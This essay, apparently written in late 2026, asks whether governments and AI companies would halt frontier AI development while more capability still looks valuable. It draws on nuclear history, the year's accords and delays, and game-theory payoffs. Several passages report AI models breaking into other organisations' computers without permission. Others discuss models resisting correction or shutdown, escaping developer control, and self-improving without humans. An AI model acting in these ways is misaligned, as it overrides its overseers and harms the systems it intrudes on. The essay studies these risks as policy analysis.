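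China's case is more hopeful. It stopped producing plutonium while far behind the United States, because it thought a small force that could strike back was enough. A state might likewise accept being behind in AI if its nuclear weapons still protected it. That depends on how much a lead in AI is worth in a conflict. Barnett and Scher list turning such a lead into decisive power over other countries among several difficult steps that an American national project would have to complete. If that step is as difficult as they think, being seven months behind may be tolerable. But if a better model could find a rival's submarines or disable its command systems, the country that was behind would see even a small gap as dangerous and would not think it had enough.

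## What have governments and AI companies given up so far?

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments and most of the leading AI companies promised some restraint. They all seem to want more capability than they have, so a serious limit should make them give something up. How much each gives up depends on how far the promise changes what it would otherwise have done, which Downs and colleagues call depth.

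How much a government or company gives up also depends on what its promise covers. A limit on use restricts what people may do with a model they already have, such as letting it choose military targets. A limit on release keeps a finished model from customers, or from most of the developer's own staff. Only a limit on development, which slows or stops work on stronger models, resembles a halt in fissile production. The table sorts the year's main measures by type of limit.

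| Measure | What it limits | Who accepted or imposed it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen understandings | Use | United States and China | Agreed in November |
| White House Accord | Neither capability nor pace; adds controls and audits | Six companies | Voluntary, with a first deadline of 31 December |
| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models | Release | US Commerce Department | Ended on 1 July after 19 days |
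| Pause on general release of new frontier models | Release | Anthropic | Lasts until its misuse filters improve |
| Delay in training the next model | Development | Anthropic | At least six weeks, until January |
| Wait before new models help with research | Development | Anthropic | A 14-day experiment |
| SAFE AI Act | Development, among other things | Nobody yet | Discussion draft in Congress |

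Anthropic is the only party in the table that has limited development, and it has limited only its own.

### Washington and Beijing

In September the two governments agreed to hold a Super Intelligence Dialogue, named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, the two governments reached understandings on minimum guardrails for AI and on keeping humans involved in major military decisions.

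These steps require governments to give up little for now. Commanders already have good reason not to hand a war over to software, and President Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise about military decisions could later put a country at a disadvantage if an army that let AI decide could act much faster than one that waited for a general. Compliance would then also be hard to check, because neither side is likely to let the other inspect its command systems. The hotline has a small drawback, since a government that reports an incident reveals some of its weaknesses to its rival.

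Neither government agreed to build less capable models. On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. The United States also imposed new curbs on chips for China. American chipmakers lose some sales, but the curbs are meant to hold back China's AI without restricting American development. Washington's 1960s proposal for equal transfers of uranium would similarly have widened the American lead over Moscow.

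Amodei's plan for slowing AI includes coordinating with China on safety, but he also wants the United States to keep its export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the AI companies closely, says in the commentary *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also asks Congress for three bills that would help slow or restrain China. Under this plan, China would have to negotiate a slowdown while the United States tried to make China fall further behind.

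On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a wider agreement among nations that humans must always keep control of AI. He said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to his office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these would limit how capable AI becomes, although Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain would give up less than the United States under a stricter agreement, because the companies that signed the White House Accord are all American.

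### What the Accord requires

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another, and said they would put safety ahead of growth even at a cost. Seventeen days later, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI joined Trump at the White House to sign the Accord on Super Intelligence.

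*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection for companies that train and deploy frontier models. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other computer systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so should an independent outside auditor. A committee of independent board members should make sure the company fixes any problems.

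None of these four layers limits development. A company could pass every audit while training the most capable model it could afford. The Accord leaves it to the company's board to decide whether the only way to fix a problem is to stop a training run.

Some of the signatories would probably have done much of this anyway. Anthropic had already promised to admit outside evaluators and had reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. Companies have commercial reasons to stop their models from hacking other organisations, but these had not always been enough. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders dismissed safety warnings from inside the company months before its models started breaking into other organisations'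 computers. An independent auditor who reported to the board might have made those warnings harder to ignore, so the Accord may lead companies to do more for safety than they otherwise would, even though it does not make them limit development.

The signatories face no penalty if they break their promises. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start". On the day of the signing, OpenAI announced a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, and the Accord does nothing to discourage this.

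In December the administration and the companies set deadlines for carrying out their "nonbinding accord" (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026, quoting the news site Semafor). The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Control standards and board reviews will follow in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The deadlines will make it easier to see who has kept the promises, but they add no limit on how capable the models may become.

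### Keeping finished models back

The government imposed the year's most severe limit on release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and they returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

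This was a deep restriction for Anthropic while it lasted, because the company would otherwise have kept selling both models. The United States gave up less, since American customers lost access for under three weeks and the models still existed. The case shows that a government opposed to AI regulation can still act against a leading company within days. But the government used export controls, which apply more naturally to supplying a model than to training one, so the case is weak evidence that it could stop development as easily.

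Anthropic has since chosen to pause the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were not good enough for what the models could do. Amodei acknowledges that this delayed some launches. The company presumably lost revenue, but it also avoided the lawsuits and reputational damage that might have followed if criminals had used an early release.

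Anthropic also delayed giving its staff full access to one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Customers would not have noticed this delay, but it may have slowed development more, because it limited how much help Anthropic's researchers could get from the model.

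It is often hard to tell how much of this Anthropic would have done without a commitment to safety. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even though it hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't. He also thinks circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

### Six weeks without pretraining

Anthropic's clearest limit on development is its decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns general abilities from an enormous amount of data. Amodei says Anthropic mainly wanted time to better protect the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, from theft. The other main reason he gives is to improve alignment, or how reliably the model follows its users' intentions and human values. He says no security incident prompted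 the decision and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Finke estimates the American lead at seven months. A six-week delay would use up about a fifth of that lead if the other American companies also waited and Chinese developers kept up their pace. The other companies have not promised to wait, so the delay puts Anthropic's own position at more risk than the country's lead.

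The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, instead estimated how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives its median estimate as two to three days, about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks, though he thinks the model slightly understates the delay.

The estimates differ so much because Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research. Its staff can still improve existing models, possibly using chips that the new model would have occupied. They can also look for better training methods and apply what they learn when pretraining begins. So the company may lose several weeks of the advantage a new model would give it, but only a few days of progress towards more dangerous models. By contrast, a state that closed a plutonium reactor for six weeks would lose six weeks of the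 reactor's output, because plutonium could not accumulate any other way.

Anthropic lost the full six weeks only if it would otherwise have started training in November. On the discussion site LessWrong, a reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would now spend its time and computing power on the later stages of training them, as part of its normal cycle. Another reader replied that using the announcement as cover for racing ahead would be egregious, and that someone inside would expose it. An employee might well expose a completely fictitious delay, but it would be harder to expose a company that had already planned a month without pretraining and then gave a more appealing reason for it.

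Investors do not seem to have thought Anthropic was giving up much. Its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). This is weak evidence, because weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption may also have raised the price. The company was also well placed to afford a delay. It had joined the stock market eleven days earlier after raising $81 billion (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

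Anthropic may give up more by moving staff than by the delay. It has indefinitely moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Good researchers are scarce, and these people can't spend the same hours making models more capable. But alignment and security work can also make a model easier to sell, so the business doesn't lose all of their time.

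January will be a better test of Anthropic's restraint. The US Energy Department closed its N-Reactor for modifications after Chernobyl and could leave it shut because it had plenty of plutonium. Anthropic has no comparable surplus of capability. If it judges in January that its safeguards are still too weak, it will give up something it wants with each further week of delay, while competitors may be training their own models.

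### Two weeks alone or three months together

After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. This wait could slow progress more than the pretraining delay. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days. He aims to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor with no human intervention or understanding.

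Lifland estimates that applying the 60-to-90-day wait to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait throughout the same period of rapid progress would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are medians from very wide ranges, but the 14-day wait has a larger estimated effect than the six-week delay, probably because it recurs with each new model and slows the research itself.

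Anthropic accepts a 14-day wait on its own, only 16 to 23 percent of the wait it would accept if the law also bound its competitors. This is some of the best evidence of how much more restraint a developer will offer when its rivals are restrained too. Part of the gap may reflect caution about a new procedure, since Anthropic calls its own version an experiment. But Amodei's reasoning about China also suggests that competition limits the restraint Anthropic will offer. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

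A commenter on StanislavKrym's post explains why a company that fears AI might still refuse to stop alone. Suppose its leaders think a good outcome is 80 percent likely if they build advanced AI first, and 60 percent likely if a less careful rival does. By their own estimate, stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely, even though both figures leave a high risk of disaster. The argument depends on leaders judging their own company to be safer than its rivals, which every company has an incentive to do. It also treats the odds as fixed, while a pause might improve them by giving researchers more time or persuading others to join.

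Lifland and his colleagues want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. They think safety will take many years, far longer than the American lead, while Amodei appears more hopeful that a slowdown at home could keep the risks very small.

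Amodei has since said he would support a pause as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, but he warned against the United States delaying alone, according to Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026). *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that he rated the chances as "very low" but said "we should try". Like the American cutoff offers of the 1960s, this proposal requires him to give up nothing unless the other side accepts. It does suggest that he would give up capability he still values if China did the same, but governments would make that decision.

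American companies have not agreed on what form a limit on themselves should take. Amodei is open to capping the computing power that companies use for AI research, but he prefers to block the training or use of models above a certain level of capability unless their safeguards have improved enough. He thinks this rewards companies for making safer technology. Lifland prefers the cap on computing power. OpenAI's leaders say laboratories should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems, while Sacks calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that a company is shaping the rules to suit itself, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). On 8 December, Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on measuring progress but not on where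 the limit should be.

Congress could impose restrictions on AI companies by passing the SAFE AI Act, which would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, place its own evaluators inside companies, and make developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions. These measures would go much further than anything in the White House Accord, because a company that wanted to go faster could not opt out. But the bill is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in December that most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not begin until the middle of 2028. In 1958, a few months' notice of a moratorium was enough for the nuclear powers to rush through their last tests. AI companies would have much longer to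 finish the models they most wanted.

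## Would a state halt AI while further capability still looked valuable?

The case for pessimism about halting AI is that leading powers stop making something dangerous only when more of it is worth little to them. More AI capability is worth a great deal, so on this view no leading power will stop developing it.

The nuclear record supports the first premise as a tendency. None of the five oldest nuclear states clearly promised to stop making fissile material while its own plans called for more. North Korea and Iran gave up things they still wanted, but they were weaker states under heavy pressure. The best exception is the American test moratorium of 1958, which Washington could have ended at any time. A handful of cases, several of them connected, can't establish a law, so the argument can show at most that a halt is unlikely.

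The second premise is true of AI's benefits, judging by how hard companies are working to increase capability. But a government deciding whether to halt would also consider the harm that the next step might do to its own country. This kind of harm hardly mattered for plutonium. Reactors were expensive and sometimes dangerous, but the plutonium itself stayed under its owner's control. A further step in AI might produce a system that its developers could not control. The net value could then be negative even if the benefits were huge, and a government that believed this would have as good a reason to stop as one that already had all the plutonium it needed.

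### The risk of losing control

Earlier arms races carried the risks of falling behind and of starting a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, adds the risk that nobody will control the result. Developers train models by rewarding the behaviour they want, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training, and developers mostly can't tell which one a model has learned. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off. A system much more capable than its operators might therefore resist correction, even if it wasn't hostile to them.

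Nuclear history has one close parallel. Before the first atomic test, physicists considered whether the explosion might destroy the earth's atmosphere. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) recounts that one of them, Arthur Compton, said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk. The physicists concluded it would not happen, and the test went ahead. Compton's remark shows that someone could want a weapon badly and still think a small chance of destroying everything was reason enough to give it up, though the American government might not have agreed.

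Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing to build superintelligence also gives reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear deterrent. If so, losing control of it would be a disaster for that state. It would also have to improve extremely fast to stay ahead of every rival's AI, which would leave its developers little time to work out how to control it. And the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's institutions, including the democracy they had set out to defend.

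A rival that expected this would have a strong reason to steal the technology or attack the project. Katzke and Futerman point out that the leader can't easily avoid both dangers. Keeping spies from copying its work would protect its lead but give rivals more reason to use force.

This argument is strongest against a deliberate race to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman distinguish such a race from trying to keep a general technological lead, so a government could agree with them and still want next year's model. Nobody knows which model will be the first dangerous one. If each of twenty successive models carried a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe, each might look worth building, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 10 percent. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that including cumulative risks of this kind in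 a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. But governments would have to add up the risks in advance instead of judging each model separately.

### Two rival states: an invented example

Suppose two equally matched states must each decide whether to halt or race. The numbers are invented. If both halt, each scores 0. A state that races alone gains 10, and its rival loses 8. If both race, each gains only 2, because neither gets far ahead. In a catastrophe, each state loses 1,000, whoever causes it.

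A state's expected payoff is its payoff without a catastrophe minus 1,000 times the chance of catastrophe. If that chance is 0.5 percent when one state races, the expected loss is 0.005 × 1,000 = 5, so racing alone is worth 10 − 5 = 5. The table shows the same calculation for three sets of chances.

| Odds if one races / both race | Both halt | Race alone | Halt while the rival races | Both race | Best choice |
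|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% / 0.6% | 0 | 10 − 5 = 5 | −8 − 5 = −13 | 2 − 6 = −4 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 2% / 2.5% | 0 | 10 − 20 = −10 | −8 − 20 = −28 | 2 − 25 = −23 | Do what the rival does |
| 5% / 7% | 0 | 10 − 50 = −40 | −8 − 50 = −58 | 2 − 70 = −68 | Halt, whatever the rival does |

At the lowest odds, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get −4, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both halted. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At the middle odds, a state should do whatever it expects its rival to do, since halting is better if the rival halts (0 versus −10) and racing is better if the rival races (−23 versus −28). This is a trust dilemma, because both states want to halt but each needs to believe that the other will. At the highest odds, a state should halt even if its rival doesn't.

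AI capability is equally valuable in all three rows, and only the odds of catastrophe change. Nobody can observe those odds, so whether a state halts depends on what its leaders believe they are. Two governments could agree on everything else about AI and still choose differently because one believes the odds are 0.5 percent and the other 5 percent.

A leader who greatly fears AI might still race, because if the rival is racing anyway, halting removes only the risk that the leader's own state would add. In this example, halting alone makes sense only if that added risk is more than one percentage point. A leader who put the risk at 50 percent with one state racing and 50.5 percent with both would race, because the expected payoff is −503 for racing and −508 for halting.

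Surveys of AI researchers suggest fairly high odds. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent. Its own model uses 15 percent, to include other disasters such as a permanent loss of human control. These figures don't separate the risk of racing from the risk of developing AI at any pace. But a leader who accepted the 5 percent figure and attributed half of it to racing would be in or near the middle row.

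Presidents may not share the researchers' view. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which sounds more like the top row. Roussel and colleagues think concern is rising. They cite expert statements, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments began to set up in 2023. These are better evidence that governments think AI needs testing than that they think the next model might be too dangerous to build.

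### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

"If we don't build it, they will" is a common reason for not halting. The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that this argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma, as do Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) in *Against racing to AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the best people at every mental task.

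Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with payoffs that an advocate of racing might assign. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They then lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. A lead of fifteen steps might be enough, but a lead of one might not be, and rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres to stay close. A state that raced ahead could also lose control of its own AI.

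At this point, racing alone has the same payoff as halting together. Restraint scores higher only when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise its payoff from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation. They ask readers to consider only the order of the payoffs, but that order depends on this last change, which anyone who expects cooperation to fail will reject. But their payoffs also leave out the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than domination by a rival. If they had included it, restraint might have scored higher without the extra points.

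In a trust dilemma, a state doesn't need to be certain that its rival will halt. With the middle odds in the invented example, halting is the better bet if the rival is more than one-third likely to halt. Katzke and Futerman use payoffs of 10 each when both states hold back and 1 each when both race. When only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if its rival is more than about 11 percent likely to do the same. They conclude that inspection could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

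That conclusion depends on how much worse it is to lose the race than to run it. Some Cold War hawks said "Better dead than Red", and Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials could reason about AI the same way. Suppose a state that halts while its rival races loses 800 instead of 8. Even at the highest odds in the table, it should race if its rival does, since racing gives it −68 and halting gives it −850. It should halt only if it is more than 95 percent sure that its rival will halt too, and inspectors would find it hard to provide that much certainty.

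Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a state might accept a risk of extinction for this reason. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, leaving the United States either dominated by China or facing a system nobody controls. A government that thought these outcomes equally bad would build. An agreement could change that decision if it lowered the chance of China building to below 10 percent.

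### Doubts about the danger and the rival

James Fearon, a political scientist known for his work on the causes of war, doubts that superintelligence is a sound basis for planning. According to Rendall and colleagues, he asks how anyone can usefully define something that people can't yet conceive of. They reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be real, as viruses were before modern medicine. That is a fair answer to anyone who puts the odds at zero. But in the invented example, halting makes sense only if a leader believes the odds are at least 1 percent, and the virus comparison can't be used to estimate them.

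Fearon also thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from superintelligence. If he is right, a state that fell behind in AI could still deter an attack, so it would lose less by halting. Doubts about what AI can do therefore weaken the case for racing to build it as well as the case for fearing it.

Another reply to the safety argument is that the country most worried about AI should lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would provide "room to maneuver", because the United States could give up some of it to work on safety when the dangerous stage arrived. Rendall and colleagues object that the United States would have to reach that stage without provoking a Chinese attack, and then care enough about safety to slow down.

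Racing also makes it harder to learn how to control AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if companies develop AI twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Much safety research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, and these are of little use if the pressure to keep up prevents a developer from stopping when a model fails.

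Other critics worry less about AI than about China. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned in 2025 that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel and colleagues report that the institute cited Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a plan, backed by more than $53 billion, to develop superintelligence. This is a company's plan rather than a government decision, though the Chinese government has presumably not objected to it.

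Rendall and colleagues argue that China isn't obviously racing to superintelligence, at least in public. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", some of whom profit from it. They also note that the US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which would be odd behaviour in a desperate race. This evidence can't rule out a secret project, but it makes it hard to say that China is certain to race.

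Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. They think that case is unrealistic, because each side's choice affects the other's. If the United States races because it expects China to, China has more reason to race, and the prediction comes true.

### What an agreement would add

If the race is a trust dilemma, governments need some way to earn each other's trust. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a global halt. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computation used to train new models. It would ban training that takes more than 10²⁴ calculations and require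 approval and monitoring for training that takes between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would immediately rule out training another model on the scale of China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. People could keep using existing models.

Inspectors would enforce the limit by monitoring AI chips. The coalition would locate existing chips and track new ones from the factory. Anyone whose chips have more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored building.

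The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods, because such methods would weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third every year. They expect only thousands or tens of thousands of people to have the relevant skills, and would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. This is probably the hardest part of the treaty to verify, because researchers can think of new methods without using monitored chips.

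Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about inspection. They argue that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and that the rest of the economy would not depend on the project until it succeeded, so inspectors could monitor it without learning much else. But they concede that this would change if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with far less computation. Rendall and colleagues expect better methods to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, so inspections may work only for a limited time.

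A state that closes its plutonium reactors needs time to restart them, but a state that halted AI under the draft treaty could resume quickly if it threw out the inspectors, because the chips that run permitted models could also train banned ones. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips but decided against it so that people could keep using existing AI.

Enforcement could make a halt possible even when leaders have little fear of AI. At the lowest odds in the invented example, racing alone is worth 5. If the other signatories could impose a penalty of 6 on a state that broke the agreement, cheating would be worth −1, and each state would do better to halt as long as the other did. The draft relies on export controls and sanctions and allows stronger action to disrupt a forbidden project. These measures would work much better against a small country than against the United States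 or China. Finke assumes that the great powers could not shut down each other's projects and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Downs and colleagues found that agreements requiring large sacrifices need strong enforcement, so reputation alone would be a weak basis for a halt if states had to give up a lot.

Governments could also make a halt more rewarding. The draft offers members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, similarly proposes letting only countries with approved safety rules import advanced chips. He points out that many steps in making these chips have only one to three suppliers worldwide, fewer than any of the controlled goods used in nuclear programmes. Such an offer should appeal most to countries that can't make the chips themselves.

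A government may also be more willing to halt if it knows when the halt will end. Scher and colleagues would keep their halt in place until researchers had spent years successfully solving problems of AI control and experts agreed that the methods worked, which could take decades. Finke recommends a five-year halt, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members couldn't agree on conditions, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. None of the eight sets of agreements Finke surveyed, on matters from warships to the ozone layer, includes conditions for ending the whole treaty.

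Under Finke's plan, a member could also leave in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. He bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. A fixed end would let companies spend the last year preparing to race. Still, five years is a more realistic request than several decades, because the nuclear halts that required a state to give up something it badly wanted all ended within about eight years.

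Even without a treaty, each country has reason to share what it learns about safety, because neither wants the other to lose control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Better safety methods would lower the odds of catastrophe and so make racing more tempting. But in the invented example, both states would still be better off, since each scores −4 when they race at the lowest odds of catastrophe and −23 when they race at the middle odds.

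### Would the leader or the follower sign?

In the 1960s the country with more fissile material proposed a halt to production, and the country with less refused. Roussel and colleagues find a similar pattern in their model of AI. They assign a safe victory a value of 1 and ask how bad a loss of control would have to be before each state would pause. In the model, a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control, but a state that wins after pausing has no such risk.

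The table gives the results of their formulas when the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about what winning requires. The leader here has an 80 percent chance of winning if both states make the same choice. A figure of 3 means the state pauses only if it thinks losing control would be at least three times as bad as winning would be good.

| State | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
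|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| Follower | 3.1 | 14.8 |

The leader will probably win anyway, so it gains little from racing and takes on a large risk. The follower will probably lose if both pause, so it is more willing to take that risk. If both thought losing control was twice as bad as winning was good, the leader would want a joint pause and the follower would race.

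Sharing the benefits of AI would make the follower less desperate. If the loser could count on 30 percent of what the winner gets, the follower would join a pause at 1.9 instead of 3.1. A leader that wants a halt therefore has a selfish reason to offer its rival a share. American chip controls have the opposite effect on China, because they make being behind worse.

The model probably overstates the leader's willingness to pause. In the model, a pause is temporary, and one of the two states, most likely the leader, still wins the prize afterwards. A halt lasting decades would require the leader to give up that victory, or at least postpone it until its lead had gone. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead as one of the drawbacks of their treaty. But the treaty would preserve that lead in its first years, and Beijing could object to that, so each government could have an honest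 reason to think the treaty favoured the other.

The United States can't solve the problem by halting alone, since China would catch up within months. Scher and colleagues estimate that even if both countries stopped but didn't restrain anyone else, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### After a warning

A serious accident might persuade leaders that the danger is real. In the invented example, raising their estimate of the risk from 0.5 to 2 percent would be enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

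But both governments would have to change their minds. Suppose an accident in an American laboratory convinced Washington that the middle odds were right, while Beijing still believed the lowest. China would race whatever the United States did. Washington would know this and race too, more frightened than before. A company or government that hid an accident would make this outcome more likely, so the two countries have good reason to use their new hotline.

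An accident could also make AI look more valuable. If a model escaped its developer's control and broke into a well-defended military network, generals in both countries would see its potential as a weapon. Suppose the odds rose to 2 percent but the gain from racing alone rose from 10 to 30. Racing alone would then be worth 30 − 20 = 10, and a state would once again do better by racing even if its rival halted.

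Nuclear history gives limited reason to expect that a scare would make a state halt AI while further capability still looked valuable. Finke cites a report that President Kennedy put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis ending in nuclear war at one in three or higher. Less than a year later the superpowers agreed to stop testing in the air, but they went on testing underground and making fissile material. The Chernobyl disaster helped close American reactors, but by then the government already had enough plutonium. In both cases the scare led governments to give up what they could most easily do without. The response to AI incidents has so far been similar. After models broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, companies accepted audits, and one delayed a training run by six weeks.

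A government that wanted to halt AI after an accident would also need the means to do it. Barnett and Scher argue that countries should build an "Off Switch" in advance, meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring that would let them stop AI development together if they decided to. Countries could agree to this while they still disagreed about the odds, because building the switch would not commit anyone to using it. But each would have to give up some secrecy by letting the others see where its chips were.

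The warning might also come too late for a limit on training to be enough. Scher and colleagues point out that once a company has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by being run, governments would also have to control the use of existing models, which would require much more intrusive inspections.
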